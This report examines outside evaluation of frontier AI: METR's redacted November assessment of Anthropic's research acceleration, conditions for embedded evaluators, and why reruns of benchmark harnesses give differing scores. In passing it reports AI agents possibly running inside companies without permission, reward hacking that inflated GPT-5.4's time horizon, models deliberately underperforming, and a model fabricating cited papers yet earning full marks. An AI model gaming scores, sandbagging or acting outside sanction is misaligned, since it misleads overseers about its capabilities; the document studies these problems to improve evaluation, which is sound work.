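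METR published its assessment on 5 November. The main public evidence for its estimate of a twofold speed-up is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. By this measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

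Most of the evidence that persuaded METR is missing from the published version, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose redactions, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz calls it unfortunate that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further.

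METR had worked under weaker terms earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. It used this access to judge whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have left the project without METR disclosing it. The October review that Anthropic could have vetoed also involved much less access. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote it from the company's internal risk report alone, and made minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

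| METR's work in 2026 | Could a company stop publication? | What could it redact? | What did METR tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, published in May | No, but it could silently withdraw first | Any non-public information about itself | Which redactions METR judged highly relevant |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Yes | Any part of the review | That Anthropic had a veto and redacted nothing |
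| Assessment of AI research, November | METR's notice mentions no veto | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |

A developer can influence a report without redacting anything. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the four companies affected the spring project. It pushed back on relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful writer drops weak claims, but one who depends on the subject's goodwill may drop too many, and no redaction notice will list them. Because companies could also leave silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left when it disliked what METR was finding.

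### What readers must take on trust

Readers can check part of the November assessment. The published chart of index scores includes points for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that the latest additions raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider could fit a different curve to the same points, but can't test the unreleased models to check their scores.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. To choose between these explanations, readers would need to know a lot about how Anthropic trains and tests its models.

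Readers have to trust METR to describe the redacted evidence fairly and to judge it well, because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The headline figure, that progress was about twice as fast, is also a judgement. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought this likely, which suggests that a few did not.

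This matters more because the public evidence isn't strong. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so METR's confidence probably depends heavily on evidence that readers can't see. Much of the public won't see even the range. The one-sentence online summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the figure "around twice as quickly" with no margin of error.

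### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On 18 September 2026, four weeks before Anthropic's announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, although those inspectors work for a regulator and METR is there only by invitation.

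The signatories want evaluators to be meaningfully independent, to keep full editorial control, and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. An AI company must not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. METR meets most of this condition. It takes no money from Anthropic, although its independence is debatable because it receives free tokens and its staff have friends at AI companies. Its editorial control was incomplete, since Anthropic could remove evidence from the report.

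Another condition is that companies embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to share their disagreements. Besides METR, SecureBio and Accenture, Anthropic was in early talks in October with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, so Anthropic did tolerate dissent. But a company could meet this condition by giving each organisation a different risk to study, so that none would check another's work. On the question of AI research, a second team with METR's access would be more useful than a specialist in another subject.

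The condition on transparency covers methods, findings, access and the terms of the work. Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without the company filtering what they say, and to publish findings and evidence. The company may redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, through a "time-limited" process. METR was open about its terms, and most of what Anthropic removed could probably count as intellectual property. If "time-limited" means that a company must finish redacting quickly, Anthropic seems to have complied, because METR published only a week after the team finished its work. If it means that redactions should expire, METR's notice gives no expiry date. Either way, the exception for intellectual property lets a company remove most of the key evidence and still claim to meet the condition.

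The signatories also want companies not to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions or reasonable choices of method. They mention secure funding and protection against lawsuits, but not against losing access, which is the bigger threat to a donation-funded evaluator such as METR.

The arrangement does best on the last condition, access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees. This includes the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable work, along with candid one-to-one conversations. The material METR lists seems much closer to what a senior researcher would see than to what a new recruit would, though "employee-like" could describe either.

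### The case for redaction, and the doubts

In October, Anthropic said that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said it can't publish this information, so trusted outsiders will read it and report their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic described its redactions in November more narrowly, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

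This is a serious argument, especially for METR's subject. A detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, and rapid acceleration is the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell which purpose mattered more without seeing the material. An evaluator could help by stating, for each important redaction, whether it agrees that publication would be harmful.

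Even before METR published, some writers doubted that access would be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. The distinction in its title is a good one, because a company can truthfully announce that outsiders saw everything, and many people will find this reassuring even though it doesn't reveal what the outsiders found.

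In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and the science of losing control of AI is too young. She thinks outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra was writing for herself, not for METR, six weeks before the November assessment.

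Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, could help set standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The November assessment falls well short of Cotra's standard, because readers must rely on METR's judgement for the evidence METR considered most informative. Cotra did allow for some redaction, and METR's table of missing evidence follows the spirit of her proposal. Of the three benefits she described, the first is weakened most. Anthropic removed information because it might help other developers, and some of that information might also have helped them manage their risks.

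Cotra thinks METR came much closer to her standard in its August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and that a careful reader can interpret the evidence in it about as well as she can. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code. So even this report would not count as reproducible in the sense used here, because an outsider can follow the argument but can't rerun the analysis.

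In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Oversight normally requires someone who can act on a finding, but METR can only publish. Anthropic announced five days later that it had met its own threshold, which may mean that METR had some influence, although the company gave expected progress as its reason.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full assessment even if the public couldn't, and unlike METR, they can pass laws. They would probably need technical advice, though, since METR's and Anthropic's researchers found the assessment difficult to interpret.

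### Deeper access, fewer people who can check

Deeper access makes an assessment harder to reproduce. When an assessor tests a public product, anyone who pays for access can run the same questions and may prove the assessor wrong. When the model is unreleased, only the developer or another outside assessor with access can contradict the findings. When the evidence consists of interviews and confidential charts, even METR could not fully repeat its own work, because the staff it interviewed now know what it concluded.

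Demanding only reproducible findings would be a mistake, because assessors would stick to released products and nobody outside the companies would examine unreleased models or the pace of research. A finding that only METR can support is better than Anthropic's word alone, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But it is weaker than a finding that others can test, and readers should treat it more as expert testimony than as a published experiment.

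Developers can reduce the conflict without publishing secrets by letting a second team examine the same material and publish its own conclusion, with neither team seeing the other's draft. Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access, so that outsiders can keep testing a version after the developer has replaced it. Technical methods for checking a result on a private model could eventually reduce the need for trust. Meanwhile, an assessor can split a report into findings that anyone can check, findings that another invited team could check, and judgements that rest on the assessor's word. METR's table of evidence is a step in this direction.

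### Keeping the developer's secrets

An assessor who holds a developer's secrets also has to protect them. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes no sensitive information was obtained in either case. It called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

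An evaluator that works with several developers is an especially attractive target for attackers. For the spring report, METR held non-public information from four leading AI companies, and a single break-in could have exposed all of it. Staff can also reveal secrets unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who move between companies may carry know-how from one to another.

They think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire, reading rooms on the company's premises, and logs of which files each visitor opened. The company can also let evaluators test a model's internals through a controlled interface, without giving them a copy of the model. Keeping the material on the company's machines gives attackers less reason to target the evaluator. But the logs could also show the company what the evaluators are looking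 for before they finish. An agreement could restrict the logs to the security team and keep them from the managers whose work is under review.

METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. This limits leaks, but it also prevents most of their colleagues at METR from checking their work.

Good security is also expensive. A university group may have the right expertise and no ties to the industry but be unable to pay for security staff or survive a lawsuit after a leak. If developers admit only assessors with strong security, they will tend to pick large consulting firms and a few well-funded nonprofits. Developers could widen the choice by paying for secure workspaces that any qualified assessor can use, as long as an outside body decides who qualifies.

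## Does a harness that runs from a clean checkout satisfy reproducibility requirements?

Many evaluations have little to keep secret, so evaluators can publish the harness for anyone to run. A harness that runs from a clean checkout meets requirements that the published artefacts be complete and usable. It does not meet requirements that someone obtain the result again, because it can run without errors and still give a different score. Even if someone else gets exactly the same score, it may be wrong.

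### A clean-checkout test in seven steps

Suppose a technician at another hospital wants to check the drug test on which a model scored 76%. She has a new laptop and the repository's address, and she has agreed not to ask the authors for help. The check has seven steps, and at each one the authors may have relied on something she doesn't have.

She begins by copying the code at a tagged commit, which is a saved version of the code with a readable label, or tag, such as "v1.0". If the authors name only the repository, she will get the latest version, which may not be the one that gave 76%. Authors can also move a tag to a different commit, so they should publish the commit's identifier, a long string computed from its contents. The usual problem at this step is a manual fix that never reached the repository.

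Next she installs the other software the harness needs. A lock file gives the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need. Without one, her installer will probably choose recent versions, and a newer version may format prompts differently or truncate long questions. The harness may also fail on her laptop because it needs a package that an author installed by hand and never listed.

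A container image, which packages an operating system's files and the installed software, removes many of these differences because it runs in much the same way on different machines. But it doesn't include the hardware, the outside services that the harness contacts, or every setting that people choose at startup. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) compares five harnesses for AI agents and describes two ways the runs depended on the machine. Four of the harnesses never specified how much text the model could take in at once, so a server setting determined the limit. The path to the working folder also contained a space, which broke some of the commands that the models wrote. With one harness and the smallest model, this error appeared in 11 of 18 tasks. Someone running identical code from a path without spaces might get a higher score.

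The technician next checks that her questions match the ones the authors used. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. She computes a checksum for her copy and compares it with the one the authors published. If the checksums differ, the cause may be a cached file. A harness may download the questions once and then reuse its local copy, so the authors could have tested the model on the March version while she downloads one corrected in June. A private dataset causes a more obvious failure, because the harness works for the authors, who are logged in, but gives her an error message.

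She then supplies her credentials, the keys that let the harness use the model and charge her account. The authors' keys may have given them a higher usage limit or early access to a model. If a judge model grades the answers, she needs access to that too, and the code has to request an exact version. If it requests the latest version instead, her run may be graded more strictly than the authors' run was.

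One command should do everything from loading the questions to printing the score. This prevents people from running steps in the wrong order and exposes manual work. The original researchers may have deleted a few blank replies from a spreadsheet before calculating their 76% score. Unless the code also removes those replies, a rerun will include them.

Finally, the technician compares the result with an expected output, which should state the score, how far a new run may differ from it, and how many questions the model answered. Without this information, she learns only that the program finished, which is weak evidence that it worked. In Wang and Huang's study, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the files that the task required, and 85 of those 127 still ended with a normal exit. Her run could also finish normally but give a misleading score. If 50 of her 1,000 questions never reach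 the model and the harness marks them wrong, a model that gets 76% of the others right will score only about 72%.

The UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, wrote something close to an official clean-checkout rule. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, lists what people must provide when they submit an evaluation to the institute. The code must pass automated checks and score answers without manual grading. If it fetches outside data, it must include tests that the download works. Submitters must also supply a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one task.

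But this standard only recommends several of the safeguards above, including exact software versions, no manual set-up, and fixed copies of websites that may change. This is reasonable for the institute, whose staff review each submission and then maintain it, but a stranger who finds the code online doesn't have that help. The standard also doesn't require a second team to get a matching score.

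### Four levels of success

A successful run can mean several things, depending on what the command does and what anyone compares afterwards.

| Level | What someone does | What success shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Runs the harness from a clean checkout | The artefacts are complete enough to use | The score may differ from the published one |
| Rescoring works | Scores the model's saved answers again | The published score follows from those answers | The model may never give such answers again |
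| Rerunning works | Puts the questions to the model again and gets a matching score | The result was not a fluke or a clerical mistake | The test may measure the wrong thing |
| The score supports the claim | Examines the questions, transcripts and scoring | The written conclusion fits the evidence | The examiner may misjudge it |

If the technician's command loads the answers saved from the original run and scores them again, she is rescoring. This costs very little and doesn't require access to the model. If the command sends all the questions to the model, she is rerunning the evaluation, which takes longer and costs more. Some repositories offer a quick trial on three sample questions, which shows that the code runs but provides no evidence about the 76%.

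With a fixed scoring rule, rescoring should give exactly the published number, and any difference points to a mistake or a missing file. A judge model makes this harder because it may grade the same answer differently the second time. The authors can address this by also saving the judge's verdicts. The technician can then recalculate the score from those verdicts and, separately, run a judge model on the answers again.

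A rerun will rarely match the original result exactly, so the authors need to state a tolerance, preferably before anyone reruns the test. If they choose it afterwards, they can make it wide enough to fit whatever result the rerun produced.

People don't have to work through the levels in order. Anyone with the saved answers can rescore them even after a company has withdrawn the model. A pharmacist can judge whether the questions are sensible without running any code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data behind its original estimates, so readers can recompute those estimates without access to the models.

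### Parra's three routes

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, November 2026) lists its own levels unusually clearly. The study trained 25 small language models, some on English stories and others on computer code, and measured how well each model's internal activity predicted recordings of human brains. It is a scientific experiment, not a safety test, but anyone who wants to check it has the same problems as the technician.

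Parra offers three ways to reproduce the work. The easiest starts from a released results file, which lets anyone recompute every reported statistic in minutes on an ordinary processor, without the trained models or the brain recordings. The second starts from the trained models and recomputes the results themselves, which requires a graphics processor (GPU) and brain data that the harness downloads from elsewhere. The longest is to retrain the models from the published text. Comparable training runs took 10 to 11 hours per model on one GPU, plus 1.5 to 6 hours to prepare the text.

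The middle route is only partly open to outsiders. Parra trained five models on each of five kinds of text, each from a different random starting point (a "seed"), but released the models from only one seed. Outsiders can therefore re-measure 5 of the 25 models but would have to retrain the other 20, which would take roughly 230 to 340 hours on one GPU at the speeds Parra gives. The retrained models would not be exact copies, because results differ slightly between devices.

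Parra also did not record which compiler turned the C programs into machine code or where the Python files originally came from, and no longer has the training logs for one seed. Anyone can still retrain, because the text itself is public, but these gaps would prevent someone from rebuilding the text collection to check whether a different selection of programs gives the same result.

Anyone can reproduce this study's results in minutes, but only in the sense of redoing the arithmetic. Parra is right to describe the three routes separately. Outsiders can't take the longest route for evaluations of commercial models because they have neither the training data nor the money.

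### Exact rescoring, unsteady reruns

Wang and Huang's study, also from November 2026, is closer to a typical AI evaluation. They gave 18 office and programming tasks, such as cleaning a data file or planning a software release, to small models that can run on a home computer. They tried each model with five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird. A fixed program then inspected the files the model had produced and scored them between 0 and 1.

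Wang and Huang reran their scoring program on every run for which they had both a score and the saved folder, and every new score matched the original.

The original team repeated 72 runs and could compare 67 of them with the earlier results. Of those 67, 29 got a different score, even though the team had set the temperature to zero to remove randomness. A task usually got exactly the same score again, but occasionally it went from one end of the scale to the other. Mingbird's average with the smallest model was 0.66 in the main collection of runs, 0.50 in a repeat and 0.43 in a third set. The same team did all of these repeats, so someone else with different equipment might see larger changes.

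The repeat run reproduced Mingbird's lead over a rival harness, goose, but not its score of 0.66. With the smallest model, the lead was 0.51 in the main collection and 0.48 in the repeat, excluding runs that a server fault had spoiled. With those runs included, the lead fell from 0.47 to 0.32, a larger change, but the lead was still clear. Authors who call an evaluation reproducible should state which of its claims they mean.

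An outsider would find some of this hard to check. The tasks, the scoring program and the code that starts each run are public, but three of the harnesses need software that Wang and Huang aren't allowed to redistribute. For one of them, the code looks in several places on the computer for an installed copy, so someone who already has another version could easily test that one without noticing. Wang and Huang share the saved runs and the analysis scripts only on request, because the files are so large. Someone with a clean checkout of the public repository can therefore run new tests, but has to ask them for these files before confirming that the old scores match.

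### What the requirements ask for

Requirements that mention reproducibility differ a great deal in what they want. Some concern the files, some the written report, and some the result.

| Text | What it asks for | Is a clean-checkout run enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ACM's Functional badge | Artefacts that are "documented, consistent, complete, exercisable" | Nearly, if ACM's reviewers are satisfied with the run and the documentation |
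| ACM's Available badge | Artefacts in a public "archival repository" | No, but the code doesn't have to run either |
| ACM's Results Reproduced badge | Main results obtained by "a person or team other than the authors" | No, outsiders must also get the main results |
| NeurIPS checklist | Instructions with the "exact command and environment" | For the question about code, yes |
| Black and colleagues | Scoring that is "fully automated", plus tests and logs | Mostly |
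| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Reports that consider including "both aggregate statistics and item-level results" | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A record of the "model version, provider, code commit hash" and full logs | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluations that show "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility" | No |
| STREAM | A report that states the "exact model version(s) tested" and much else | No, but authors don't have to release code |

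The ACM awards its badges to research papers, and a paper can earn one without the others. For the Functional badge, independent reviewers check that the artefacts work and are relevant to the paper. A clean-checkout run gives them most of what they need. For the Available badge, authors must store their artefacts somewhere with a plan for keeping them permanently accessible. A personal web page doesn't qualify, even if the harness on it works. Nobody has to test the code for this badge, so a paper could earn it with a broken harness in a suitable archive.

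Only the Results Reproduced badge requires someone else to get the main results, within the ACM's tolerance. If the technician runs the drug test and gets 75%, she has probably met that standard. If her run finishes but prints 58%, the artefacts are functional, but she has failed to reproduce the result.

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. For the 2025 conference, authors had to answer whether the paper disclosed all the information needed to reproduce its main experimental results and, separately, whether they had released the code and data with adequate instructions. They could answer "no" to the second question and still have their paper accepted, since some code can't be public. They also had to answer a question about error bars, which a clean-checkout run doesn't provide.

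Authors fill in the NeurIPS checklist themselves. Reviewers can see and challenge the answers, but NeurIPS doesn't require anyone to run the code. A "yes" is the authors' promise that a careful reader could reproduce the work, and doesn't show that anyone has.

NIST AI 800-2 is still a draft, as far as public records show. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network of AI institutes was still citing the draft in July. NIST has since published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance, so an evaluator can't strictly pass or fail it.

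The draft recommends that evaluators track their results, look for bugs, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an "emerging" practice. A clean-checkout run helps with only part of this. A harness could run on any computer even if the evaluators published only an average score and no individual results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that NIST should make repeated runs a basic part of the evaluation method. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts at each question as a setting that evaluators can adjust to balance cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and found that the same agent often got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions.

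Their argument also affects what should count as a matching rerun. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. One always fails on the same 30%, so its users can learn to avoid those tasks, while the other fails on a different 30% each time. If an outsider reruns the second agent and gets 70%, the averages match, but her run and the published one failed on different tasks. She would notice this only if the original team had published a result for each task. Measuring an agent's consistency also takes repeated attempts, and five attempts cost about five times as much as one, so a small team may prefer to spend the money on more questions.

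*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for third-party evaluators from institutes in nine countries and the European Union. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed it in July 2026 and built on NIST's draft. It covers tests that software scores and leaves the special difficulties of testing AI agents to other documents.

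The network recommends that evaluators label each version of an evaluation, so that people can trace a result to the code that produced it. It also recommends keeping full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, with separate logs for any judge model. Evaluators who follow this advice can rescore their own work years later. But the network asks them to *retain* the logs, which doesn't require publishing them, so an evaluator could follow the advice exactly and leave outsiders with nothing to rescore. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute, in a companion article, argues for as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive material such as details of chemical weapons.

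The network also acknowledges that outside evaluators may lack the resources to do everything it recommends, but it does not say which items they should prioritize. Saving the logs and the exact model version seems a good place to start, because it takes little effort and nobody can reconstruct either one later.

The EU Code of Practice has more force, since its signatories commit to following it. According to the network, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both inside and outside the test conditions. Running the harness successfully doesn't alone show any of this. Paskov and colleagues, who wrote partly for the people drafting the Code, count an evaluation as reproducible only if its results are consistent, so a developer needs at least two results to compare.

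Paskov and colleagues also make two allowances that would help developers. They recommend a "secure release" of code and data, which doesn't have to be public, so a developer could presumably give the material to the AI Office alone. They accept that reproducibility may not suit every type of evaluation, as long as evaluators carefully justify leaving it out. Interviews with experts would be an example.

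*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a standard for written reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with advice from 23 experts. A report that follows STREAM states how many questions the test had, how many times the authors ran it, which safeguards were active, and how they checked the scoring. If a judge model did the grading, the report also states whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other judge models.

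These details would let a reader notice many of the problems that a clean-checkout run can miss, such as an unpinned model or a score from a single lucky run. But McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation itself. They also warn that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate every result, because the model or the test may be private. A company can therefore follow STREAM without releasing any code, and a flawless public repository doesn't meet the standard if the team fails to explain what its score means. For details too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body read them and vouch for them in the report.

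A buyer or regulator who asks only for a "reproducible" evaluation could receive any of these. A hospital that wants more than working code should write into its contract that someone outside the supplier's team will rerun the test on a named version of the model and get a score within a stated margin of the original.

### Reproducing a wrong number

METR's test of GPT-5.4 is an example of a result that people could have reproduced and still got wrong. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert needs, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success at each length. The model's "time horizon" is usually the length at which that chance falls to 50%.

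OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking, which means getting credit through a shortcut.

Anyone who applied the original scoring rule to METR's saved runs would have got 13 hours every time, without discovering the problem. Rerunning the tasks would probably have given a similar figure, because the model could have found many of the same shortcuts again. Both attempts would have counted as successful reproductions. The reviewers found the error because they checked how the model had succeeded as well as whether it had.

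The correction also required a judgement about what counts as cheating, and that judgement mattered even more when METR tested a later model. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted the disputed attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Anyone with the data could reproduce either number. Evaluators could help readers by marking each disputed attempt in the data they release, so that others could apply their own rule and see how much the score changes.

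Clean packaging can even preserve a flaw that lets models cheat. The international network lists several such flaws, including solution files left in the test environment. If a container image includes one of these files, everyone who downloads the image will give the model the same chance to find it. Their scores may then agree closely, but they will all be too high.

Wang and Huang's perfect rescoring had a similar weakness. More than half of their scoring program's checks looked only for a file or particular text. In one task, a model had to summarise research papers from a supplied list. It cited 28 different papers by identification number, invented 22 of them, and received full marks. Wang and Huang then asked two reviewers to grade 60 runs without seeing the scores. Both reviewers independently judged the content wrong in 8 of the 34 runs with perfect scores. The program's scores are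 easy to reproduce because it gives the same run the same marks every time, including full marks for those 8 runs.

Some errors make a result meaningless without making it look suspicious. In part of Parra's study, the stories were too long for the models to process at once, and the code kept the beginning of each story instead of the most recent part. As a result, at 411 of 1,317 points the model received the same text as at an earlier point, although the listener had heard more of the story. The measured similarity between models and brains was close to zero for every model on these stories, which a reader could have taken as a finding about brains. Parra noticed the cause, explained it and declined to interpret the numbers.

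Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's list of problems includes tasks that nobody can solve because a file is missing, and models that refuse to answer or deliberately do badly. If a model refuses a third of the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge, its low score may be repeatable and still be a poor measure of what it knows.

For this reason OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for such behaviour every time they run an assessment. They may not need to read many. If the drug test's answer key is wrong for 30 of its 1,000 questions, every clean-checkout run will repeat those mistakes, and comparing scores will not expose them. A pharmacist who checks 50 questions at random has about a 78% chance of seeing at least one of the 30, since 1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78. If she checks 100, the chance is about 95%. She still has to recognise the mistake, so the authors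 should choose someone who knows the subject and did not help write the key.

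## Why can the same evaluation give an outside party a different score?

If an outside party reruns an evaluation and gets 67% when the published score is 72%, they have to decide whether chance explains the gap or whether their set-up differs from the original in a way nobody noticed. Chance usually accounts for a few points. Differences in set-up can have no measurable effect, or they can move a score by more than 20 points.

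### Random sampling

A model picks each token, or fragment of text, partly at random and continues from what it has already written, so one different token early on can change everything after it. This matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent that opens a different file in the first minute may end up with a different answer.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for agents to repair. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

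Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the averages do. In one set-up, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times, so it solved more than a third of the tasks in some attempts and failed them in others. These figures apply to one benchmark and a few models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this spread isn't the same everywhere, and that evaluators should measure their own before they call a small difference in scores an improvement.

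### Rounding at temperature zero

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it, even though a model at that setting always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then diverged, with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run it looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and fixed the fault.

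Scores can differ because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the result to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the type of processor, how many processors share the work, and how many requests they handle in a batch.

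These tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reports a run in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same request may produce different output depending on which other requests the server processes with it. People who use a company's model over the internet can't control which requests those are. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the sampling.

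Yuan and colleagues ran small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, but varied by about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Test length probably explains much of this difference, since each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The variation almost disappeared when the researchers used a number format with more digits. However, that format takes more memory and computing, and an outsider who rents access to a model usually can't choose it.

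Running a model at temperature zero can also change its score. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An outside party that chose zero to make its rerun more reproducible would have reported a score 11 points lower.

### Models that change or disappear

If a company has changed the model it serves under a given name, an outsider's score may change in ways that are hard to predict. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With the OpenCode harness, the old model solved 19 tasks in its only run and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs, a gain of 18 percentage points. With another harness, mini-SWE-agent, the old model solved 22 tasks and the new one solved 21 and 20 in two runs.

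Companies also withdraw models, sometimes in the middle of a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 models to mark school essays in Portuguese and English. To check that the models stayed the same, the study had each of them mark 12 fixed essays ("identity canaries") at the start, partway through and at the end. Claude Sonnet 4 failed all 12 checks and has no English results because its provider restricted access to it as a legacy model after the Portuguese essays and before the English ones.

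An evaluation team could publish canaries, a small set of questions with the scores its model got on them, for an outsider to try before paying for the full test. Canaries are more useful when a service keeps answering under the same name but behaves differently than when it refuses a request, which is easy to notice.

### Prompt format and answer extraction

A harness has to present each question in some format and then extract the answer from the reply. A correct program can be recorded as the model's failure if the harness cuts the reply off too early and loses the end of the program, or if it leaves in a sentence of explanation that stops the program from running.

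*dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, September 2026) used its own evaluation harness to rescore four rival models and compare them with the models it introduced. All were diffusion language models, which can fill in text in any order rather than only from left to right. Across 18 comparisons, the new scores differed from the published ones by a median of about 2 points, a small gap for a separately written version of the tests.

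Two gaps were much larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dream-7B scored 44.5% against a published 57.9%. Its developers had let it choose tokens partly at random, turned off the rule that cuts a reply where the answer seems to end, and cleaned up the replies with a separate program. Xue and colleagues, who used one fixed procedure for every model, attribute the gap to these choices, but the two scores can't show how much each choice contributed. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP, another programming test, against a published 75.9%. Its developers had used a version with 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used one with 500.

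The new scores were lower than the published ones in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Developers know how to get the best scores from their own models, and Xue and colleagues were comparing these models with their own, so each side's incentives would make the published scores higher than the new ones.

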